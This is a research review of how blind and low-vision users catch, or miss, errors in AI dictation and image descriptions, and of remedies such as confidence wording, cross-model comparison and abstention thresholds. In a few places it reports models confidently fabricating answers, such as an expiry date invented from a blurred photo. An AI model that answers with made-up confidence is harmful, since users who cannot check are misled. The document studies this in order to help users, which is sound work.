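The sighted participants normally checked their dictation by eye, yet they were about as certain as the blind participants and missed about as many errors. Hong and colleagues suggest that blind participants may trust dictation too much because they have rarely seen its mistakes on a screen. That could be true in daily life, but it doesn't explain these results well. The researchers also suggest that people may have stopped listening closely because the software got about 96% of words right, which fits both groups.

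### Slowing down the doubtful sentences

Speech software can estimate how likely its own transcription is to be right. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, used this estimate to change the playback. They had 48 sighted people read 40 sentences each to Google's speech recognizer, listen once to the result and say whether it contained an error. Every participant tried four kinds of playback:

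| Playback | Correct judgements | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| All at normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| All slowed (140 words a minute) | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slowed only when the software's confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep first when the software's confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

The only statistically significant difference was between slowing the doubtful sentences and slowing everything. The five-point gain over normal playback could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.1).

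These percentages are much higher than the 42% in the dictation study, but they measure an easier task. Participants scored a point for correctly accepting an error-free sentence, and they could reject a bad sentence without identifying the error. When they tried to locate the errors, they found 49% overall but only 2% of added words.

The slower voice may have worked partly as a warning, since participants knew what it meant. In a pilot test, the software's confidence was low for about 85% of the sentences with errors and 25% of those without. A participant who ignored the words and answered "error" only when the voice slowed could have been right roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The beep gave the same warning and didn't seem to help, but scores with the beep and with selective slowing didn't differ significantly. We can't tell from this experiment how much people gained from hearing the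 words more clearly.

Slowing speech below a normal pace didn't reliably help in either Nowrin and Vertanen's study or Hong and Findlater's earlier one. Nowrin and Vertanen contrast their result with the earlier finding that slow speech helped, but Hong and Findlater found that 300 words a minute was too fast, with no significant difference between 200 and 100.

### From dictation to photos

When someone dictates a message, they know what the text should say. A blind person who photographs a tin may have no idea what the app should say. The share of errors a person catches depends on both their knowledge and their listening. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that conflict with something the user knows, and *n* the chance that the user notices such a conflict. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the share of wrong answers caught is

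*f* × *n*

In dictation, *f* is close to 1 because nearly every error conflicts with what the speaker remembers saying. The dictation studies are therefore mainly evidence about *n*, which was about 0.42 for blind people's short messages and 0.25 for their longer ones.

With photos, *f* can be much lower. Suppose that half of the app's wrong answers conflict with something the cook knows, and that she notices 42% of these conflicts. She then catches 21% of the errors. If a braille display let her notice every conflict, she would catch 50%. She would still accept the other half, and no change to the audio would help, because those answers don't conflict with anything she knows.

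0.42 is probably too low for short answers. One wrong word in a 25-word sentence is easier to miss than a wrong label that says only "apricot". In Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment, the app spoke just a product name, and participants caught 49% of the errors. People who heard "apricot" while holding a can of mango presumably heard the word correctly. They accepted it because the two cans felt the same, and they would have read the same wrong word in braille. The similar miss rates in the grocery and dictation studies therefore probably have different causes.

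Speech is likely to matter more when an answer describes a layout. Liu and colleagues built TouchingSpace, a spoken map assistant, with a blind co-designer who had also lost some hearing. The co-designer "got totally disoriented" when walking round a familiar campus with Gemini Live. The researchers then traced the campus on the co-designer's palm, which overturned a mental map the co-designer had held for years. The co-designer complained that the voice assistant could describe the line between two points but could hardly describe the area.

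TouchingSpace puts the map on a laptop's trackpad, which vibrates when the user's finger enters a building. If the assistant says the theatre is northeast, the user can move a finger that way and check. Tapping a key replays the last answer. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried the system, and some checked spoken directions by hand. The study wasn't designed to measure how many more errors this let them catch. There may have been few errors to catch, since the assistant answered at least 95% of direction and distance questions correctly in earlier tests.

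None of the camera-tool studies described so far gave people the same wrong answers in both speech and braille, so the role of audio in over-trust is inferred, mostly from research on dictation. A direct test could give blind braille readers descriptions with the same kinds of error, half spoken and half in braille. This would exclude blind people who don't read braille, a restriction that Hong and colleagues avoided by letting participants compose their own messages. It would also be worth varying the length of the descriptions, because the dictation results suggest that speech makes errors hardest to catch in long ones.

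### Does a confident voice win more trust?

An answer can sound confident because of its wording or the voice that speaks it. With a traditional screen reader, most of the confidence comes from the wording, but live assistants such as Gemini Live have more natural voices, which could make an answer sound more confident.

Some evidence suggests that wording affects how well people catch errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for flaws in an AI's step-by-step explanations. They noticed fewer flaws, especially omissions, when the explanations had a confident tone, yet their trust ratings hardly changed. The study concerned reasoning rather than photos. A braille display would convey confident wording as well as speech does.

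The evidence on voices is less worrying. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short medical cases on a screen and chose one of three diagnoses. A voice presented as an AI then agreed or disagreed with them, and they chose again. Each person heard a human-like voice in four cases and a flat, machine-like one in the other four. They rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent.

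Participants' behavior didn't match their trust ratings. They changed their diagnosis in 46% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and 1% of those where it agreed. The voice didn't significantly affect how often they changed it, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. The voice also had little effect on how much their confidence rose or fell.

The experiment compared a human-like voice with a mechanical one, which isn't quite the same as comparing a confident voice with a doubtful one. The human-like voice included breaths and the German equivalent of "um". Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research showing that hesitations like these affect how confident a speaker seems, so they may have reduced the voice's appeal. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, and today's best live assistants may sound more human than either.

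The participants were mostly young and presumably sighted, and the researchers didn't count any diagnosis as correct. So the 46% shows how easily a spoken answer could sway people who had little knowledge to judge it by, but not how often it led them to make a mistake.

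## Do sighted people trust the same outputs less?

Sighted people who can see the photo probably trust wrong answers about it less than BLV people do. Sighted people who can't see the photo also believe some wrong answers, and there is only weak evidence that BLV people believe more of them. Even people who can see an image may not check the AI's answer against it. In one experiment, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when an AI had suggested the wrong rating.

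### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing blind and sighted people's ratings of an app tells us little, because the two groups photograph different things and ask different questions. Both groups need to judge the same answers. Some of the sighted people also need to judge them without the photo, because the groups differ in more than their ability to see it. A sighted person has seen many blurred photos and knows what a camera can miss. She may also use these apps less often, and read their answers instead of hearing them.

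A blind person photographed a packet of non-dairy cheese and asked for its expiry date. The photo was too blurred to show the date, but an early version of Google's Gemini answered "06 05 2023". A sighted person could see from the photo that the model had made the date up. A sighted person given only the question and the answer would be in nearly the same position as the blind person. If she believed the date just as readily, being unable to see the photo would explain the blind person's trust, but if she doubted it more, something else would be contributing.

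Let *B* be the share of wrong answers that blind people accept, *S* the share that sighted people accept without the photo, and *V* the share that sighted people accept with it in view. Then

*B* − *V* = (*B* − *S*) + (*S* − *V*)

The last bracket is the effect of seeing the photo, and the first covers every other difference between the groups. If *B* is 55%, *S* is 45% and *V* is 5%, the photo accounts for 40 of the 50 percentage points between *B* and *V*. Researchers who left out the middle group might attribute all 50 to blindness.

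### The same answers, judged by both groups

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to this design. The researchers took 600 photos and questions from BLV people, including the one about the cheese, and collected long answers from six models and from people experienced in describing images. Then 20 BLV and 20 sighted people judged 360 of the answers, which came from the human describers, Gemini and GPT-4V (the OpenAI model behind the first Be My AI). Sixteen of the BLV evaluators were totally blind and four were legally blind.

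The evaluators worked under four conditions:

| | With the picture | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Sighted** | Saw the photo | Had only the question and the answers |
| **BLV** | Got a short description of the photo by a crowd worker | Had only the question and the answers |

Each person ranked the three answers to each of 12 questions, then rated 36 answers from 1 to 3 on several qualities, including plausibility (how likely the answer was to be correct). Sighted people who could see the photo rated correctness instead of plausibility. If Huh and colleagues split the evaluators evenly, each condition had ten people, just enough to rate every answer once.

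Sighted people with the photo rated Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness and helpfulness than answers from the other two sources, explaining that the information was wrong. The blind and low-vision groups rated answers from all three sources as highly plausible, with an average of 0.84 out of 1.

An automatic check suggests that the sighted people were right about Gemini. Huh and colleagues compared the models' answers with short ones from crowd workers, and Gemini scored 0.46 against GPT-4V's 0.68. The check was rough, since it gave the human describers only 0.60. But Gemini clearly did poorly on unanswerable questions. Crowd workers had marked 230 of the 600 questions as unanswerable, usually because of the photo, and Gemini identified only 14% of those as questions it couldn't answer.

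In interviews, BLV evaluators said that detail made an answer seem more correct and that doubt made it seem less so. GPT-4V and the human describers gave more detail than Gemini, but they also expressed doubt more often when a photo was poor. Gemini's answers averaged 16 words, compared with 73 for GPT-4V, and rarely mentioned photo quality. The effects of detail and doubt may have roughly cancelled out, so that a short answer such as "06 05 2023" seemed about as believable as a careful paragraph.

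The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of trust. One group judged plausibility and the other judged correctness, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The 0.84 combines BLV people who got a description with those who didn't, so it can't show whether the description helped them. The photos also belonged to strangers, so accepting a wrong answer had no practical consequences for the participants.

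### Sighted people without the photo

Comparing BLV people with sighted people who didn't see the photo could separate the effect of blindness from that of lacking access to the image. Huh and colleagues concluded that these sighted people's ratings were a poor stand-in for BLV people's. They write that BLV evaluators tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did, and extra details less relevant. If so, not seeing the photo doesn't fully explain BLV people's trust.

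This finding is much weaker than the one about Gemini. Huh and colleagues plotted the group averages but didn't quantify the gap between BLV people and sighted people who didn't see the photo. The statistical tests they name are for repeated ratings by the same people, so they suit comparing the three sources within a group better than comparing two groups. With about ten people in each group, a modest gap could easily be due to chance.

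Even if the gap is real, blindness may not be the cause. The evaluators worked from spreadsheets, and researchers read the questions and answers aloud to BLV people who couldn't use the sheets with a screen reader. Sighted people presumably read the text themselves. Some of the difference could come from listening rather than reading, especially with 73-word answers. Sighted people may also have a better sense of which details a phone photo is likely to show.

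*Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences* (2024) points to a similar difference in taste. Automatic scores that compare a description with a human-written one matched sighted people's ratings more closely than BLV people's. But the two groups could prefer different descriptions and still be equally good at doubting the wrong ones.

Sighted people believe some wrong answers when they can't see the image. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), online workers saw a question about a picture, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture. The workers, who were presumably sighted, had to say whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge, and could earn a bonus for doing well. Each version of the experiment had 30 participants and 300 judgements for each of two question sets,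 one of which came from blind people's photos.

A typical wrong answer came with plausible reasons. When asked what time of day a photo showed, a model answered noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak. The correct answer was afternoon. The explanation never gave the time on the clock, an omission a reader could easily miss.

In the other set of questions, adding a score for the quality of the explanation cut the rate at which participants believed wrong answers by 15.4 percentage points, so that rate must have been at least 15.4% without the score. He and colleagues tested no blind people, but the result shows that sighted people who lack the picture can make the same mistake as BLV users, even when they can earn money by being careful.

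The dictation experiment also supports this, since blind and sighted listeners missed about the same number of errors when neither group could see the text. Based on these studies, lack of visual access probably explains a good part of the difference between BLV people and sighted people who can see the photo. It is unclear how much other factors contribute.

### Following the AI with the image in view

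Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence. Researchers have studied it mostly in people who could see that evidence, such as radiologists, whose job is to examine the image in front of them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image appeared beside a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

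*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got 54.5% of the ratings wrong when the AI was wrong. Blind participants in the grocery study accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong labels, but the two figures measure different things, because a radiologist can give a wrong rating without copying the AI's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* uses a stricter method for trainees in breast imaging, counting an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. The figures in the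 left-hand column include any help from the AI's correct suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

The results also don't show what went wrong. A radiologist might have glanced at the mammogram and accepted the suggestion, or studied it carefully and seen what the suggestion led her to expect. Which of these happened matters for BLV users too, because easier checking wouldn't help much if people check and still perceive the wrong thing. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023), the researchers planned to use eye tracking to learn more about how radiologists make these decisions.

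*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

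Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study weren't. But in both studies, the people who knew best what to look for were misled least. Seeing an image helps someone catch an error only if they can also interpret it.

Evidence from radiology is of limited use for understanding how sighted people check an app's description of a tin of soup, because reading a mammogram is hard, while nearly any sighted adult can read "chicken soup" on a label. A sighted cook who looks at the tin will almost certainly notice if the app is wrong, so her main risk is not looking.

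### Bird-watchers and their app

Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, is closer to the tools that BLV people use. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 Merlin users, held in July and August 2022. All but one used the app at least once a week.

People interviewed about a bird identification app called it trustworthy and said they trusted it, but they also said they checked its identifications and accepted only some of them. Their knowledge of birds and the situation both affected how they judged an answer. The interviewers asked whether they would recommend the app to a vet treating a sick bird of unknown species, or use it on a game show with money at stake. Some decided against using it when the stakes were high.

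BLV people said much the same about medicines and fizzy drinks. Both groups say they trust a tool in general but doubt particular answers, and take more care when a mistake would be serious. So the interviews give little reason to think sighted people have a more sceptical attitude.

Kim and colleagues didn't count how many wrong identifications their participants accepted, so their study doesn't show how well sighted people act on their scepticism. They also recruited participants partly through a birding chat group and Twitter, and people who enjoy identifying birds may enjoy checking the answer. Someone who just wants a bird's name might accept the first one offered.

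Even with a good view of a bird, a user may be unable to check the AI's identification. Seven of the 20 participants knew little about birds. A beginner can see that a bird is small and brown, but that won't rule out other small brown species. A user who identifies a bird from a recording may never see it.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish trust from confidence. Following earlier definitions, they say that trust requires some vulnerability, meaning that the person could lose something if the AI is wrong. A rating with nothing at stake measures confidence. By that standard, the 0.84 for plausibility in the experiment with the cheese measures how believable BLV people found the answers, but not whether they would have risked anything on them.

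### What 1,735 people said about accuracy

The largest comparison of disabled and nondisabled AI users comes from the American Foundation for the Blind, which surveyed 1,735 US adults between July and October 2025. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 665 had neither. All of them used AI at least occasionally, so the survey left out anyone who distrusted it enough to avoid it. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues published the first results in *The AI Quagmire* in March 2026.

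Among people who used AI to describe images or read text, 56.3% of disabled users called the results "mostly accurate", compared with 46.4% of nondisabled users. More nondisabled users chose "somewhat accurate" (32% vs. 25.9%).

AFB's second report, in August, had a cleaner sample. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, removed 83 people who had skipped the later questions or turned out not to use such tools. Of the 622 who remained, 290 were BLV, 168 were sighted with other disabilities and 164 had no disability. The gap narrowed from ten points to seven:

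| Rating of AI descriptions | Disabled users | Nondisabled users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extremely accurate | 9% | 7% |
| Mostly accurate | 59% | 52% |
| Somewhat accurate | 27% | 36% |

68% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users gave the tools' accuracy one of the top two ratings. With samples of this size, the usual margin of error on that nine-point gap is also about nine points, so the true difference could be from almost nothing to about 18 points.

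More than a third of the disabled users could see, so the comparison isn't strictly between blind and sighted people. If only the BLV users rated the tools more highly, the gap between them and sighted people would be larger than nine points. But the sighted disabled users may have rated the tools just as highly as the BLV users did, in which case blindness would explain none of the gap.

AI captions, which turn speech into text, showed the opposite pattern. Only 50% of disabled users called them mostly accurate, against 59% of nondisabled users. Silverman and colleagues think this suggests that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in image descriptions. That may be true, but the survey is poor evidence for it because only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing. The other 473 could hear the speech and compare it with the text, so their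 ratings are weak evidence about people who can't check.

BLV people who say the apps are accurate may also be right. They might photograph simpler things or use better apps, and so get more accurate answers than sighted people do. The survey didn't collect the apps' answers, so it can't show which group judged their accuracy more correctly.

### Who gets hurt by errors?

AFB also asked people whether a mistake in an AI description had ever hurt them or made their life harder. Among BLV users, 61 (21%) said yes, compared with 29 sighted users (about 9%), of whom 14 were disabled and 15 were nondisabled.

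In two of the examples, people caught the AI's errors before they caused harm. One person used AI to help with tax forms and would have filed them with serious mistakes "if I had not checked the information with a human". Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin ointment and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", which was obviously wrong for an ointment. The error would have been far harder to catch if the AI had said to apply the ointment four times a day when the label said twice.

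Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users suffer more from errors because they can't confirm an answer by eye, and because some of them use the tools for riskier things, such as financial and medical information. More frequent use may be a third reason. In their data, 51% of BLV users used AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. (The published percentages for sighted users add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong, but the gap is large.) Someone who uses a tool daily has seven times as many chances to meet a harmful error as someone who uses it weekly. BLV users reported harm only about two and a half times as often as sighted users, so each answer may have been no more likely to hurt them than to hurt a sighted user.

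These reports also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Blind and low-vision users probably miss more errors than sighted users do, so the survey could understate the harm to them.

### People who can't check and people who don't

Sighted users can often check at a glance but may not bother, while BLV users may want to check and have no good way to do it. Both can end up believing the same errors. Let *s* be the share of wrong answers that a person checks, and *k* again the chance that a check catches the error. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the share of wrong answers that the person accepts is

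1 − *s* × *k*

Suppose a sighted cook checks the label for half of the app's wrong answers and catches the error every time she looks, so she accepts 50% of the errors. A blind cook checks 90% of them by shaking or feeling the tin, but this reveals the error only half the time, so she accepts 55%. The blind cook is much more careful but accepts about as many errors. A barcode scanner would help her a great deal but would hardly help the sighted cook, whose checks already catch every error.

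In practice, the sighted cook wouldn't ask an app to name a tin she can read. She is more likely to ask about things she can see but can't interpret, such as a bird, a rash or a menu in Korean, and for those *k* may be well below 1 even if she looks carefully. So sighted people can best check the AI's answers to questions they rarely need to ask it. In the AFB survey, 60% of sighted users had AI read text for them, but the survey doesn't show how much of that text they could have read themselves.

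Researchers have measured only parts of this contrast. The mammogram and aneurysm studies measured how far people follow an AI when they can see the image themselves, but only for images that are hard to read. Nobody seems to have measured how often sighted users of everyday camera apps skip an easy check. The evidence that BLV users want to check but can't comes from interviews.

Some claims about BLV people go beyond what the researchers measured. Huh and colleagues state that BLV people use model answers "without further verification". Their evaluators had no opportunity to verify anything, so the experiment can't support this, and the interviews about checking contradict it as a general claim. Silverman and colleagues write that BLV participants relied on sighted people to check image descriptions, which fits the interviews better, but they don't report how many participants did this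 or how often.

The grocery study had no sighted group, so its 54% can't be compared directly with a figure for sighted people. Researchers could get that figure by giving sighted people the same products and the same wrong labels, once with the packaging covered and once with it in view. The covered condition would show how many errors sighted people catch by touch and suspicion alone. The uncovered condition would show how often they look at the packaging to check, provided that nobody asks them after every label whether it is correct.

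## What helps users catch more errors?

Blind and low-vision people catch more errors when a tool points out where several AI descriptions of the same photo disagree. Adding a warning to a single description has helped much less. Other remedies stop some wrong answers before the user hears them, but they require extra photos or leave some questions unanswered. Few researchers have counted how many errors blind and low-vision users catch with these remedies.

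### Wording the doubt

MacLeod and colleagues followed their six-person Twitter study with an online experiment. They gave 100 blind and visually impaired people ten tweets with AI captions, each introduced by the software's confidence in it. Every participant got one of four wordings throughout. For a caption with 80% confidence, they were:

| | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
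| **Number** | "There's an 80% chance that's..." | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's..." |
| **Words** | "I'm really confident that's..." | "There's a small chance I could be wrong..." |

People were slightly more sceptical of captions that didn't fit their tweets when the wording stressed that the caption could be wrong. Their average trust in those captions was 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for people whose captions stressed being right (*r* = 0.17). A randomly chosen rating from the first group would be lower than one from the second about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. Expressing the chance of error in numbers worked about as well as expressing it in words.

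The evidence for even this small effect is a little weaker than it looks. The statistical test seems to have treated each person's four ratings as coming from four different people, which exaggerates how certain the result is. All four ill-fitting captions were also at least partly wrong, so any fall in trust would have looked like an improvement.

When captions fitted their tweets, people rated them as more helpful for understanding the image if the wording stressed that the captions could be wrong (4.0 out of 5, against 3.8). MacLeod and colleagues were pleased with this pattern, but two of the four captions that fitted were wrong. The "bear" was two otters, and the "broccoli" was pasta with pesto and basil. The wording may have encouraged people to judge captions by how well they matched the tweets, which doesn't help them catch plausible errors like these.

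People's trust varied surprisingly little with the stated confidence. It averaged 2.0 for captions with confidence of 94% or more and 1.96 for captions with 25% or less, even though some people had heard "There's a 95% chance I'm wrong". The online questionnaire's $5 reward may have attracted some careless answers, which would shrink any difference, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix over-trust by reading out a number.

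The confidence score can also be wrong, and rewording it doesn't fix that. One group heard that there was "no way" the software was wrong when it had identified an alligator as a horse. Overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5 across all respondents and didn't differ significantly between the groups that heard different wordings.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

An app built on another company's multimodal model may have no confidence score to read out. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel instead looked at differences between answers, reasoning that an unreliable answer may change when someone asks the same model again or asks another one. Alharbi and colleagues had found that blind people already compared apps in this way, but comparing several long descriptions by ear is hard work.

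The 15 participants all used screen readers and had tried AI description tools. Nine were totally blind and six could perceive some light. Each person judged descriptions of nine images, with up to four minutes per image to say aloud which claims seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. They got one description for three of the images and a list of nine descriptions for another three, with three from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

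For the remaining three images, another model had merged the nine descriptions. It split them into separate facts and joined conflicting versions with "or", so a coffee table might have "a marble or glass or wood top". It also summarized which details matched across models, which conflicted, and which came from only one model.

The results, from 45 trials with each format, were:

| | One description | List of nine | Merged version and summary |
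|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Rated reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Excluding the remaining flags, which concerned opinions or were irrelevant, 78% of the flags on single descriptions were correct, compared with 80% on lists and 88% on merged versions. People who had more descriptions to compare flagged many more bad claims, and a slightly larger share of their flags were correct, so they weren't simply doubting everything.

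People became suspicious for different reasons when they had one description than when they had nine, which helps explain this. Of the 24 claims they flagged in single descriptions, 13 were flagged for lacking detail, five for sounding hesitant, and four for involving things that participants knew models often get wrong, such as numbers. One woman complained that a description of medication left out the dosage and ingredients. That omission is a real fault, but looking for missing details would not catch a wrong dosage. When people had nine descriptions, in either format, inconsistency prompted 209 of their 219 flags.

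Chen and colleagues report that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the merged version. The ratio is correct (2.62 to 0.53), but people didn't necessarily catch 4.9 times as large a share of the errors. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, so they probably contain more errors. If a round bottle was called square only in the seventh description, a person given a single description would probably never have encountered that mistake. The paper doesn't report how many wrong claims each format contained, so readers can't calculate the share of errors people caught, which was about half in the grocery study.

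### Less trust or better trust?

The fall in rated reliability from 5.78 to 3.93 is harder to interpret. The researchers treat it as a step towards better calibration, but they picked all nine images because they were hard. Three had layouts or figures that models struggle with, such as a washing machine's control panel. Three were poor photos, and three called for a subjective judgement, such as whether an outfit matched. On images like these, anything that lowered trust would have looked like better calibration, even a recorded warning to doubt every description.

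A fair test would also include easy photos that the models describe correctly. If people's ratings for the hard photos fell while their ratings for the easy ones stayed high, their calibration would have improved. Lower ratings for both would mean that people had only become more suspicious. There is some reason to worry about this, since one participant flagged a correct figure for Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

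False alarms also matter more when errors are rarer. With the merged version, participants made about 2 correct flags and 0.3 false alarms per image. If everyday photos produced a tenth as many errors and people raised the same number of false alarms, they would make about 0.2 correct flags and 0.3 false alarms per image, so roughly 60% of their flags would be wrong. The real figure may be lower because the models would probably disagree less on easy photos, but nobody seems to have measured it.

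### When the models agree on a mistake

Comparing descriptions can't expose an error that they all share. One model's three answers come from the same training, and different models are trained on similar material, so they may all fill a gap in a label with the same likely word. If the cook's photo shows only CHICK, all nine descriptions could include "chickpeas", and the summary would list chickpeas as a point of agreement.

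She would then be surer of the wrong answer. A participant in the experiment said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure". Suppose an app misidentifies 20 of the cook's 100 tins, and other models disagree with it about 12 of those 20. If she rejects every disputed answer, she avoids those 12 mistakes but still accepts the other eight, because the other models gave the same wrong answers.

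Disagreement between models can also be useful when it doesn't reveal which answer is right. One participant heard one model describe a medicine bottle as square and another describe it as rounded. He pointed out that if he were holding the bottle, he could feel its shape and would then distrust the model that had got it wrong. The disagreement showed him which detail to check, and he could have checked it by touch in a second.

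Thirteen of the 15 participants found the plain list of nine too much to keep track of by ear. Eleven ranked the summary as the best format, although some found the merged description overwhelming too. Fourteen preferred some comparison to a single description. When they could try the system on their own images, they mostly chose serious ones, such as a dosage label, a wounded finger and the predicted path of a tornado. They might not want to hear long lists of disagreements about everyday items such as tinned food.

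### Exploring a picture by touch

ImageExplorer, an app from the University of Michigan, lets people look for errors themselves. The user moves a finger across the screen and hears the name of each object they touch in the photo. According to the university, a second layer describes an object's parts, and audio cues help guide the user so they don't miss anything.

The app can reveal conflicts between its caption and its object labels because they don't all come from one model. For example, the caption might say that someone is holding a tennis racquet, while a user exploring the image by touch finds two statues and no racquet. Anhong Guo, one of the app's developers, said the approach was "to stitch together a bunch of AI tools" in the University of Michigan's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls*. In a 2022 study with 12 blind people, Guo and colleagues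 compared the app with Facebook's and Seeing AI's ways of exploring images, and found that exploring generally made participants more sceptical of imperfect captions.

The method works better for scenes than for product labels. Touching the cook's tin in the image might bring up "tin" and perhaps "text", which fits chicken soup as well as chickpeas. If the object labels are wrong in the same way as the caption, exploring the image will only confirm the mistake.

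Exploring an image by touch takes effort. Nair, Zhu and Smith (2023) built extra tools for it in *ImageAssist* because users scanned images inefficiently and missed things. One tool lists the areas of an image and uses a beacon to guide the user's finger to the chosen one.

*ImageExplorer Deployment* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports on 12 months in which anyone could download the ImageExplorer app. In that time, 371 people explored images 694 times, fewer than twice each on average. Users found only 39.1% of the objects in the first layer, and someone who misses most of the objects can't safely conclude that a particular object isn't there. The low use suggests that few people made the app a habit, but it doesn't prove that they disliked it, since some may have downloaded it out of curiosity.

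### Giving no answer

An app can also withhold uncertain labels, as the grocery app did by responding "Don't know". Hong and Kacorri recorded 216 of these responses and about 360 labels, so the app gave no label for about three in eight photos. Still, 24% of the labels it gave were wrong. Nobody used a version without "Don't know", so we can't tell from the study how many errors withholding labels prevented.

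A stricter rule would have blocked more errors, but also more right answers. How strict an app should be depends on what the user will do with the answer. Let *e* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *m* the chance that the user accepts it if it is, *L* the loss from acting on it and *V* the value of a right answer. On average, the user is better off without the answer when

*e* × *m* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *V*

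Suppose a right answer saves the cook a three-minute call to a volunteer, and she accepts 54% of wrong answers, the rate in the grocery study. If opening the wrong tin wastes 10 minutes, the app should withhold its answer when the chance of error is above 36%. If the wrong answer is a dose that puts her in hospital for two days, it should withhold its answer above about 0.2%. One fixed threshold can't suit both tasks, and the app may have no way to detect which one she is doing.

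Multimodal models make this harder because they produce sentences rather than a score for each possible label. They also often answer when they should decline, so telling them to say "I don't know" isn't enough.

### Facebook's threshold

In 2016, Facebook launched automatic alt text to describe photos in the news feed. The software recognized about 100 concepts, such as "pizza" and "snow". Facebook required each to have a precision of at least 0.8, meaning that at least 80% of the photos given that label really contained the thing. Because of this strict requirement, many photos got no labels. The software could identify at least one concept in just over half of all photos.

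A threshold like this applies to each item separately, so a long caption can still contain an error. Facebook's example caption, "two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor", lists six items. If each item has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all six will be right 74% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, this falls to 26%.

Facebook also tried telling users how sure the software was. Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, say that this made the system feel "ominous or robotic" to test users and made them believe it less. Facebook dropped the ratings and relied on the threshold. A little more doubt might have been useful, but people may not enjoy using a tool that keeps reminding them of its limits.

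Every caption began with "Image may contain". This wording is honest, but it appears in right and wrong captions alike, so it can't help users tell them apart.

*Automatic Alt-text* (2017) reports a two-week field study that randomly assigned about 9,000 VoiceOver users to get automatic photo captions or not. Those who got captions found photos easier to interpret and more engaging. In the survey, 42% of them said it was extremely hard to tell what recent photos were about, compared with 73% of those without captions. These results measure ease and enjoyment, so they don't show whether the threshold kept anyone from believing something false.

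Better models later reduced how much the threshold left out. Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) describes a version that recognized more than 1,200 concepts. Screen-reader users had told the company that accuracy mattered most, so it still left out concepts the software couldn't identify reliably. Captions now began with "May be", and users could open a panel with the number, position and relative size of the things in the photo.

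### Scoring the explanation

A model can also explain its answer, and other software can then check the explanation. He and colleagues did this for the experiment with online workers who couldn't see the picture. They gave each explanation two scores between 0 and 1:

- **Visual fidelity:** One model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and a second answers them from the photo. The score is the share of the details that it confirms.
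- **Contrastiveness:** The software hides the answer and calculates how strongly the explanation supports it compared with the alternatives. An explanation that would fit several answers gets a low score.

For the photo that a model wrongly said was taken at noon, the checker confirmed only half of the details, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" at 0.98, but it also supported "afternoon" at 0.72, which reduced contrastiveness to 0.57. Multiplying visual fidelity by contrastiveness gives a low score of about 0.29, which is a good reason to doubt the explanation even though it had sounded convincing.

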